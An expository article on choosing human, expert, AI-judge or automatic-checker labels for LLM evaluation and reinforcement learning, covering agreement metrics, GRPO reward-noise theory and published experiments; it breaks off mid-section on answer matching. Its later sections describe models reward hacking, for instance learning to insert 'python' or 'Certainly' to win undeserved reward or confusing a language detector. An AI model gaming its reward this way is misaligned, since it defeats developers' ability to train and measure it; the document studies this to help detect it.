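# Choosing human, expert, AI-judge or automatic-checker labels for each kind of query

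## Four sources of labels and how agreement between them is measured

A label is a recorded judgment of how well a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answered a query. It may mark a response as acceptable or unacceptable, give it a score, or name the better of two responses. The four sources of labels are lay raters, experts, a second language model acting as judge, and programs that check answers automatically. The most expensive labels can cost about a million times as much as the cheapest. The sources also make different mistakes, so one that works well for arithmetic may work badly for a question about contract law.

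Developers use labels to score a model on a benchmark, where its result is the share of its responses to a fixed set of queries that are labeled acceptable. They also use labels to build preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one marked, so that a model can learn what people like. A third use is as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses to a query and a label source gives each response a number, the reward. The training program then adjusts the model to make responses like the highly rewarded ones more probable. Over many rounds, the model comes to produce whatever earns reward, including responses that earn it only because of the label source's mistakes.

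### What each source receives, returns and costs

A lay rater is a person without special training in the query's subject, such as a crowdworker or an ordinary chatbot user. The rater reads the query, one or two responses and some instructions, and returns a click or a rating. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a price of $0.083 per label on the crowdwork platform Prolific for labelling hate speech in TikTok comments. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of opinions about particular features of a product or service, three crowdworkers labelled each example, at a total cost of about £0.41 per example. Such prices can understate the cost of usable labels, because some labels have to be discarded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), raters had to decide whether "they" meant one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples,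 but the researchers also had to pay the unreliable ones, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Locally recruited students cost $68.75, more than the crowdworkers' initial price but less than their price per 100 usable examples.

Experts have the training or licence the question requires. They receive the same material, often with source documents, and may return reasons along with the verdict. An oncologist's time can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and some labelling tasks take several hours, so a two-hour case could cost $1,000. Oncologists are also hard to recruit, because there are few of them and most are busy treating patients.

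*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI judge with the formula E ← P(x ⊕ C), in which the model P receives a prompt joining the item x to a context C and generates text that yields the evaluation E. The context holds the instructions and sometimes a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a reference answer (a trusted answer for comparison). The verdict can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two responses, or a selection from a list. Labels for the TikTok comments cost about $0.001 each from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Assuming some 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per example, the sentiment study estimates a cost of $0.0025 per example for a model on one's own machines and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is about as much as a crowd label. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* gives no cost figure for its models, on the grounds that a provider's price does not reflect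 the resources a model consumes.

An automatic checker usually receives only part of a response: the final number, the code or a formal proof. It compares the number with an answer key, runs the code against unit tests (small programs that call it with known inputs), or passes the proof to a system that verifies each step. It returns pass or fail. Each check typically takes very little computing time, and most of the effort goes into writing the key or the tests beforehand. For many queries, nobody can write them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes questions with short, specific answers, which can be checked automatically, from open-ended questions, for which a rule-based checker is extremely hard to write. Most people still make this distinction.

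### How judge models became standard

Before 2023, the cheap alternative to human raters for open-ended text was a formula such as BLEU or ROUGE, which counts the words that a response shares with a reference text. These formulas are fast and perfectly consistent, but they give low scores to good answers that are worded differently from the reference. A language model that could read both texts seemed likely to combine the speed of a formula with judgement closer to a human reader's.

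Zheng and colleagues supplied the evidence that made AI judges respectable. Their MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. The researchers also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human in 85% of cases, compared with 81% for two humans. These results led to the often-repeated claim that a strong judge model agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with one another.

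The paper contains most of the qualifications. The 85% excludes tied and inconsistent votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with 33% for two random judges. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two models, from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% when one model was plainly better. Many pairs were of the second kind because the models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a small model without chat training. The human labelers counted as experts because most were graduate students, but a graduate student who judges a question outside her own field gives a lay label. In mathematics, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then put that solution in the prompt as a reference. The researchers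 also acknowledge that the study "largely neglects safety". The 80% figure therefore describes agreement on general chat in 2023, across a mix of easy and hard comparisons.

Other collections of items gave much lower figures. Gu and colleagues ran GPT-4-turbo on 2,553 pairs from varied sources, each in both orders, and found 61.5% agreement with the human label. The judge agreed with only about 30% of human ties, but it also reached just 68 to 69% on pairs with a human winner, so ties explain only part of the gap. *JudgeBench* (2024) consists of difficult pairs where one response is objectively correct. A judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.6% on it overall, and between 50.7% and 75% depending on the category. Today's models are far stronger than any of these, but among these judges, which were of broadly one generation, "agreement with humans" varied by almost thirty points with the choice of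 items and the treatment of ties.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) questions four assumptions behind the use of AI judges. The first is that a judge model can stand in for human judgement. Researchers usually defend this by showing a correlation with human scores, which proves little if the human scores are unsound. In the summarisation benchmark SummEval, for example, annotators rated "fluency" on a five-point scale under a written definition. Researchers later gave judge models other definitions and scales, then compared the results with the original ratings. The second assumption is that judges are capable evaluators, although they often follow their own reading of a criterion and confuse one criterion with another. The third is that judges scale, which raises a concern about circularity because developers use closely related models to generate training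 data, reward responses and grade the finished product. The fourth is that judges are cheap. The paper accepts that they are generally cheaper, but points to energy use, displaced workers and the example of Amazon's crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk, which researchers also welcomed as cheap and where data quality later declined. This position paper reports no new experiment. It argues that few people have validated judges for the uses they put them to, which is compatible with some judges being very good.

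### Raw agreement, kappa and Youden's index

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label:

pₒ = (items with the same label) / (all items)

Two raters who never looked at the items would still agree on some of them, and on nearly all of them if both used one label nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = Σₖ p₁ₖ · p₂ₖ

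Here p₁ₖ is the share of items to which the first rater gives label k, and p₂ₖ is the same share for the second. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Using the random-judge rates of 50% and 33% as pₑ gives approximate kappas of 0.70 for GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench and 0.49 for its 66%. The corresponding human values are 0.62 and about 0.45.

Kappa treats the raters as equals. When one set of labels comes from people whom everyone is prepared to trust, it is more useful to ask how often the other source errs in each direction:

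TPR = (acceptable responses that the source accepts) / (all acceptable responses)

FPR = (unacceptable responses that the source accepts) / (all unacceptable responses)

J = TPR − FPR

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and J is Youden's index, a measure from diagnostic testing. J is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a source that accepts good and bad responses at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts bad responses more often than good ones. Safety papers often count harmful responses as the positives, which changes both rates but not J.

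Suppose trusted people have labelled 1,000 responses and found 50 unsafe. The first judge labels every response safe. The second catches 30 of the 50 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe ones.

| | Always "safe" | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses flagged, of 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Safe responses flagged, of 950 | 0 | 95 |
| Raw agreement pₒ | 95% | 88.5% |
| Chance agreement pₑ | 95% | 83.75% |
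| Kappa | 0 | 0.29 |
| TPR (safe responses accepted) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| FPR (unsafe responses accepted) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| J | 0 | 0.50 |

The second judge agrees with people on 30 + 855 = 885 responses. It flags 12.5% of all responses where people flag 5%, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.125 + 0.95 × 0.875 = 0.8375, and kappa is 0.0475 / 0.1625, or about 0.29. The useless judge's raw agreement is six and a half points higher. Raw agreement alone therefore cannot show whether a judge is informative. Readers also need at least the proportions of the two labels, and preferably both error rates.

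Kappa ranks these two judges correctly, but its value still depends on how common unsafe responses are. Give the second judge 500 safe and 500 unsafe responses, with its error rates unchanged, and raw agreement falls to 75% while kappa rises to 0.50. J stays at 0.50. For this reason Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for choosing a judge, or balanced accuracy, which is simply (J + 1) / 2. Their argument starts from what a judge does to a measured rate. If x is the true share of unsafe responses, and unsafe responses count as the positives, the judge reports

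y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

so that a true difference Δx between two models shows up as J · Δx. The second judge would report 12.5% unsafe for a model whose true rate is 5%, and 14.5% for a model at 9%. Both figures are far too high, and the gap has shrunk from four points to two, but the order is right. The first judge would report zero for both. In training, too, J bears on whether a judge's labels help or do harm.

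The choice of measure also matters with real judges. Collot and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety policy. The first judge missed 20 of the 83 violations. The second missed 36 but raised fewer false alarms. The second had higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but the first had higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. In a simulation of 100,000 such choices, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked the models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy. That advantage is moderate, and the simulated judges had error rates anywhere between 0 and 1, a wider spread than a developer would normally face. J can also mislead because it weighs both kinds of error equally. Of the 125 responses that the second judge in the example flags, 95 are safe. A developer who means to block every flagged response will want to see TPR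 and FPR separately.

Some real judges behave much like the always-"safe" judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had judge models assess the same responses in six languages and compared each judge's verdicts across languages. On queries about regulated advice and automated decisions, the model Command-A gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time on whether the response was safe and 99.9% of the time on whether it was a refusal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles more than two sets of labels, was only 0.09 for safety and 0.00 for refusal. Almost every response received the same label, so the high raw agreement doesn't show whether the judge is reliable. The low alpha doesn't prove that the judge is unreliable either, because chance-corrected measures can drop sharply when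 one label dominates, as the researchers warn. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes the same pattern between three different judges, whose kappa averaged 0.118 although their raw agreement in one category was high.

How high a kappa should one expect? People who are qualified to judge do not agree perfectly (sometimes for good reasons), and their agreement on the same items sets the human ceiling. With three raters it is the average over the three possible pairs:

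ceiling = [κ(1,2) + κ(1,3) + κ(2,3)] / 3

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used average kappa to compare how well 54 judge models agreed with three people and how well those people agreed with each other. Both humans and models graded the same 1,994 answers against a reference answer. The average kappa between the people was 0.801, and a few judges agreed with them slightly better than that, at up to 0.813. Correlation, the older measure, would have let weaker judges pass. In the paper's illustration, a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 can have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of 0.45. A much smaller check in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable model behaviour, found a judge–human kappa of 0.71, which is close to the human–human kappa of 0.76 on the same task. Matching the human level of agreement does not show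 that the people are right. For healthcare, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects kappas between 0.59 and 0.88 from ten studies. A kappa of 0.59 could mean failure on one task and full human performance on another, depending on how well people agree with each other on each task.

### Why the choice belongs to the query class

All these measures are averages over a set of items, and the choice of set matters as much as the formula. A judge that is right on 95% of 900 ordinary chat queries and 50% of 100 hard ones has an overall agreement of 90.5%. That seems high enough to justify using it everywhere, but on the hard queries it is no better than a coin toss. It therefore makes sense to choose a label source separately for each query class, a group of queries similar enough that a given source has roughly the same error rates on all of them.

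Reporting J for the whole set does not remove the problem. For example, a set might contain 500 cooking questions with 450 acceptable responses and 500 dosage questions with 50. A judge that accepts every cooking response and rejects every dosage response has a TPR of 450/500 and an FPR of 50/500 over the whole set, so its J is 0.80. Within each class its J is zero, because its verdicts depend only on the topic.

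Published breakdowns suggest large differences between classes of query. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the type of task explained more of the variation in how often repeated verdicts flipped than the choice of judge, but this is weak evidence because the study used only two judges and 29 questions. Earlier, when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the verdict stayed the same for 86% of mathematics questions and 36% of humanities questions. GPT-4 also accepted many wrong answers in mathematics, so a consistent verdict is not necessarily correct. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that most judges were much more consistent across languages on responses to violent queries than on regulated advice.

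The definition of a query class should also include the question the judge is asked. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of eleven languages inspect 179 solutions to mathematical word problems. Kappa was 0.932 on whether the final answer was correct, but 0.093 on whether a failed solution had noticed a key detail and then dropped it. Two sets of human raters reached 0.659 with each other on that second question. Most of the gap came from the prompt, because the same model reached 0.636 against the second set of raters when it was given the humans' instructions word for word. The pooled results also hid where the judge over-reported this kind of failure. It reported the failure 1.81 times as often as people did overall, but the ratio was 4.18 in one group of two problems, where the Bengali and Chinese translations had lost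 a clause that the answer depended on, and 1.17 everywhere else. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two judge passes over 600 outputs agreed 71.3% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 90.3% for "no failure" down to 0% for one subtle kind of error. Those categories are types of failure rather than classes of query, but an overall average can hide differences between query classes in the same way.

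Dividing queries into finer classes makes the judge's accuracy in each class harder to estimate. In the example of 1,000 responses, the judge caught 30 of the 50 unsafe ones, which is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true catch rate from about 46% to 74%. Splitting those responses evenly into ten classes leaves five unsafe cases in each, too few to tell a good judge from a useless one.

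## When a judge's label is worse than no label

A judge whose verdicts carry no information wastes the time and money spent on it. A judge that errs consistently in one direction can do more damage, because developers may train a model on its verdicts or use them to choose a product. Whether the labels did harm depends on what would have happened without them, which differs between training and evaluation.

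### What "no signal" means

In reinforcement learning, two kinds of reward contain no information about quality, so Youden's index is zero for both. A constant reward gives every response the same number, which leaves the model unchanged because the training method described below compares responses to the same query. A random reward, set by a coin toss, does change the model, since some responses to each query will score higher by chance, but over many queries it should favour acceptable responses no more than unacceptable ones.

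The constant reward is the cleaner baseline because it leaves the model unchanged. A judge's labels for a query class are therefore worse than no signal if, after training on them, the model gives fewer acceptable responses to that class than before. For preference data, the corresponding danger is a judge that picks the better response in fewer than half of the pairs.

In evaluation, a reader without a score relies on what she already knows. If she knows nothing and has to choose between two systems, she will pick the better one half the time. A judge's score is worse than none if it leads her to the better system less often than that. A score can be far from the true value and still be useful. The judge that reported 12.5% and 14.5% unsafe responses for models whose true rates were 5% and 9% ranked them correctly. For someone checking whether a model stays under a fixed limit of, say, 10%,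 the same scores would be worse than none, because both models meet the limit and both would appear to fail it.

### How Youden's index sets the direction of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a judge's errors do under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models on automatically assigned rewards. For each query the model produces a group of responses, and the judge gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The program then computes an advantage for each response:

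Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the rewards are equal, the program makes no update.

Let p be the probability that the model's response is unacceptable. An acceptable response earns TPR on average and an unacceptable one earns FPR, so the expected reward is

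q = (1 − p) · TPR + p · FPR = TPR − J · p

In a large group r̄ is close to q, and σ is close to √(q(1 − q)). The expected advantages are therefore

acceptable: (TPR − q) / σ = J · p / σ

unacceptable: (FPR − q) / σ = −J · (1 − p) / σ

The gap between the two is J / σ. Since σ is positive, the sign of J alone decides which kind of response gains. The judge from the earlier example has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.40. If the model is right half the time, q is 0.65, σ is about 0.48, and the gap is about 1.05. A perfect judge would give a gap of 1 / 0.5 = 2, so the imperfect judge still favors correct responses, but by about half as much.

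To describe a whole training run, Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for how p changes over time, with η as the learning rate:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) comes from averaging the updates over both kinds of response. The other reflects how little a probability near 0 or 1 moves when the model's underlying parameters change. Unacceptable responses disappear if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move in either direction, although small groups will make it fluctuate randomly. Among judges with a positive J, errors change only the speed, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". A J of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps as a perfect judge.

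The equation also implies no change at p = 1, because a model that never produces an acceptable response gives even a perfect judge nothing to reward.

Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty keeps the process from reaching either extreme, which limits the damage from a judge with negative J, but the resulting model is still worse than the starting one.

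Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with 10,239 Python programming problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, which the researchers flipped at random with fixed probabilities. They trained the model five times in each condition, for 1,410 steps each time, and measured how many of 594 other problems it solved on the first attempt.

| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved |
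|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% |

The results in every row go in the predicted direction. The last row is the most alarming, because the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems even though a judge with a J of −0.1 is only slightly worse than a coin toss and would be right 45% of the time on a balanced set of responses. A second cause probably added to the fall. Rad and colleagues suspect that the deteriorating model wrote longer responses, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, so the real J may have been lower than the one they had set.

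The experiment supports "rate, not fate" less well. When training stopped, the runs with noisy rewards were still below the run with clean ones, and Rad and colleagues leave open where they would have ended with more training. Wrongful rejection also did less harm than wrongful acceptance, even though J was 0.3 in both rows. One possible reason is σ, the standard deviation in the formula. While most responses are still wrong, a judge that approves very few of them produces a small σ, so each approval counts for more.

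Other experiments with random errors mostly agree. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, giving a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, at a J of 0.4. The theory predicts only slower learning at that J, so a positive J doesn't guarantee that a model will learn, even when the errors are random.

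### A harmful class inside a good average

GRPO compares only responses to the same query, so each update depends on the judge's J on that query, not its J across the whole set. The closest measurable substitute is J on that class of query.

Suppose that 90% of queries belong to a class that the judge handles well and 10% to one that it handles badly, and that half the responses in each are acceptable:

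| | Large class | Small class | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of queries | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.155 |
| J | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.705 |

In the small class, the judge accepts 50 of every 100 acceptable responses and 65 of every 100 unacceptable ones, but pooling the classes hides this. The pooled TPR is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86, and the pooled FPR is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.155. The pooled J is therefore about 0.71, which makes the judge look good.

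If each class followed Rad and colleagues' equation separately and training went on long enough, the share of acceptable responses would rise from 50% to 100% in the large class and fall from 50% to 0% in the small one. Overall, it would rise from 50% to 90%. Someone relying on the judge's labels would miss the loss even when looking at the small class alone, because the judge's acceptance rate there would rise from 57.5% to 65% as the responses got worse. Giving every response in the small class the same reward would have kept the acceptable share at 50%, so the judge's labels are worse than no labels on these queries.

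The calculation above assumes no spillover between classes, but in practice training on one class can affect another. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, J on each flipped question was −1, and the model improved anyway. It presumably couldn't tell which questions were flipped, so what it learned from the other 60% carried over. But when a query class has a recognisable subject, a model can learn a separate habit for it. For example, it can tell questions about drug doses from questions about cooking. A developer would have to measure how much the good training carries over to the badly labelled class.

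Even with 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable responses from the small class, the 95% interval around a measured J of −0.15 is about −0.29 to −0.01, which only just excludes zero. Getting that many responses from the class by randomly sampling all traffic would require about 2,000 trusted labels.

### How a good judge can reverse a ranking

In evaluation, a positive J keeps two systems in the right order as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. It often doesn't. Suppose that system A truly passes 70% of a test and system B passes 60%. On A's responses the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, and on B's a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. The reported pass rates are

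A: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.59

B: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.66

The judge ranks A and B in the wrong order even though its J is respectable on both, at 0.7 on A and 0.6 on B. The reported rate equals FPR + J · x, where x is the true rate. The J · x term is 13 points higher for A, but the FPR is 20 points higher for B, so B is reported 7 points ahead. Closely matched systems are the most vulnerable to this error. If J were 0.65 on both and A's true rate were ten points higher, the order would reverse whenever B's FPR exceeded A's by more than 6.5 points.

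A larger test makes the wrong choice more likely, because it reduces the sampling noise that might have let A come out ahead by luck. A reader with no score would choose A half the time, but a reader with a score from a very large test would choose B every time. To fix this, evaluators can measure the judge's errors separately for each system, using responses that trusted people have labelled, and correct the scores for those errors.

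A judge's error rate can vary a great deal between the systems it judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers whose false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models it judged became stronger, presumably because stronger models make more plausible mistakes. Such errors would tend to exaggerate the stronger system's lead. The judge would reverse the ranking only if the weaker system's wrong answers were more convincing than the stronger system's, which could happen if the weaker system's developer had trained it on the same judge's verdicts.

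### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Rad and colleagues' derivation assumes that a judge's error depends only on whether the response is acceptable. Such errors are random in that the model cannot do anything to cause them. But many real errors depend on other features of the response, such as its format, length or use of a particular phrase. If the model can learn to produce such a feature, it can exploit the error.

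Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error in a setting where they always knew the truth. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, two open models, to add and subtract long decimal numbers, using a correct checker to which they had added one specific fault at a time. After 500 steps they measured how often a single attempt gave the right answer:

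| Fault added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common way of setting out equations | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Also accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
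| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by a few points and OLMo3-7B's by up to 13.5. Systematic rejection did little harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at the start included nearly all the right ones. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo3-7B learned to confuse the language detector.

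Systematic acceptance was much more harmful. With the 10% tolerance, almost every response was passing by about step 50, after which the rewards no longer separated right answers from nearly right ones and progress stopped. The word "Certainly" had a similar effect. These models plateaued below what a correct checker would have achieved but above where they had started, so by the earlier definition the faulty labels were still better than none. However, part of that gain was available without labels. Lowering the untrained Qwen3-1.7B's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes its word choices less random, raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

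The "python" fault left both models worse than before training, although J was never negative. The checker accepted every right answer throughout, so TPR was 1 and J = 1 − FPR could not fall below zero. The equation rules out collapse under those conditions, but it treats all wrong responses alike. Here the checker rewarded any response containing the word "python" and otherwise rewarded only right answers. The models learned to write something that looked like Python code and then invent its output, which is an unreliable way to do arithmetic. Once every response contained the word, every reward was 1, so the rewards could not restore the earlier method.

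Why did "python" do so much more harm than "Certainly"? Egashira and colleagues explain it by what they call conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) · Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the responses yᵢ in Sₜ

Sₜ is the set of responses containing the trigger t, and A* is the advantage a perfect checker would have assigned. If C is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. "To the result" began with a C of 0.27 and appeared in 12.1% of responses. It came from a sensible habit of adding one number after another, and the model settled at 68% correct. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but had a C of −0.13. The model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering and ended at 2%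 correct. "Let me verify" had a similar C of −0.14 but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It faded during training, and the model reached 89% correct.

Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the model as well as the judge. Another model in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault was harmless to it. A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee a safer judge. Egashira and colleagues kept only half of the tolerance range, so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer errors, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to overshoot or undershoot.

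This evidence comes from one arithmetic task, with faults that the researchers planted and that worked every time. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they stopped exploiting it. Judge models' errors are less regular than the planted faults, which may protect them somewhat. Still, Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a judge model supplied the rewards for mathematics and five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. They also describe a case where incomplete unit tests let wrong programs through for 800 steps without the model learning to exploit the gaps. People can also deliberately try to fool a judge, which is a separate security problem.

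Measuring J before training cannot show whether an error is exploitable, because the relevant FPR is on responses the model has not yet learned to produce. Developers can check for exploitation during training by having a trusted source relabel some responses. Using that source for some of the rewards also helps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct checker on one step in ten rescued most of the runs that would have reached a plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it on one step in two.

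### How accurate a judge has to be in practice

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers to directly compare a judge's accuracy on a fixed test with the results of training a model on its verdicts. The test has 1,000 questions from mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with a reference answer, one correct response and one incorrect response. Because half the responses are correct, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with different judges giving the rewards. The judges' accuracies on the test were 60.95% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (J = 0.22), 81.1% for Qwen3-1.7B (0.62), 92.0% for Qwen3-4B (0.84) and 94.8% for gpt-oss-20b (0.90).

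Training with the two most accurate judges gave significant gains on three sets of mathematics problems. Yan and colleagues write that training with the weaker judges "may even degrade the model's capability". Gupta and Joshi describe the same result more definitely, saying that judges with accuracy at or below 81% left the model worse than it started, while those at or above 92% improved it.

Under the simple theory, a J of 0.62 is well above zero and should have slowed learning, not caused a decline. One possible explanation is that J was lower on the training problems than on the test. Yan and colleagues also built a harder test from responses on which strong judges disagreed, and accuracy there dropped steeply. Of its 1,000 responses, 291 are correct, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave the right verdict on 339. Even if it accepted all 291 correct responses, it rejected only 48 of the 709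 incorrect ones, so its J was at most 0.07. If it accepted fewer than about 88% of the correct responses, its J was negative. The same calculation for Qwen3-1.7B gives a J of at most 0.32. These cases are unusually difficult, but if the training problems contained many like them, J would be much lower there than the main test suggests.

Exploitable errors could also explain the decline. Yan and colleagues attribute it to "substantial bias in reward assignment", which is consistent with this explanation, but they list detecting such exploitation as work they have not done. A model already tuned to follow instructions may also have had less to gain and more to lose than the untuned models in Rad and colleagues' experiment. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

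The comparison covered one trained model and a handful of judges, none with an accuracy between 81% and 92%, so it doesn't establish either figure as a threshold. Both figures also depend on the judge having a reference answer. Without one, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, and its J from 0.84 to 0.49. A developer who chose it for the higher accuracy would have a much weaker judge than expected on questions without an answer key.

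### The dispute over random rewards

An experiment in *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, casts doubt on treating a random reward as a neutral baseline, as we have so far. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Since random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain, it is fair to question how much of it depended on correct labels.

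The gain is real, but Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and most of the benefit disappeared on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Researchers disagree about the cause.

Shao and colleagues base their explanation on clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a piece of text. They argue that with random rewards, this limit makes training favour, on balance, whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a code-like style, which helps it with these problems. Rad and colleagues leave any such effect out of their analysis because they assume steps so small that clipping hardly matters.

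*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points instead to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi report its finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also tested random rewards, inverted rewards (1 for wrong solutions and 0 for right ones) and rewards for matching a common wrong answer. On uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the switch from reasoning to recall to specific layers of the network. Its tests count a question as contaminated if the model got it wrong before reward training and right afterwards, which assumes some of what the paper sets out to explain.

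*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It finds the bias from clipping too small to carry a useful signal, and it reports that random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's data can't explain. It argues that clipping mainly makes a model's output less varied, which helps a model that is already strong. Egashira and colleagues got a jump from 20.6% to 53.3% by lowering the sampling temperature, which shows how large such an effect can be, though their model and task were different.

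Contamination seems the best explanation for the size of the gain on MATH-500, since the gain shrinks so much on newer problems. But it cannot be the only cause if models without that contamination also improve. None of the three explanations requires the coin tosses to contain information about the answers, so the result is consistent with the claim that training on labels with J = 0 teaches a model nothing about which responses are right. It does mean that improvement after training is weak evidence that the judge's rewards were accurate. In this case, at most 7.7 of the 29.1 points could be credited to correct labels. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers compare their results with a run that uses random rewards, train models from more than one family, and test them on problems published after the models' training data was collected.

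## Automatic checkers and their errors

Rad and colleagues used unit tests to determine which programs were correct, then measured how much damage wrong labels did. Many developers trust automatic checkers in the same way. A checker normally gives the same verdict every time, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. But it tests only what it was programmed to test, so it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

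### Answer matching

Answer matching is the usual checker for mathematics problems with a short answer. It has three steps:

1. Extract the final answer, usually from a box or after a phrase that the prompt told the model to use.
2. Normalise it, for example by deleting spaces and putting fractions into a common form.
3. Compare it with the answer key, either as text, as a number within some tolerance, or as an algebraic expression.

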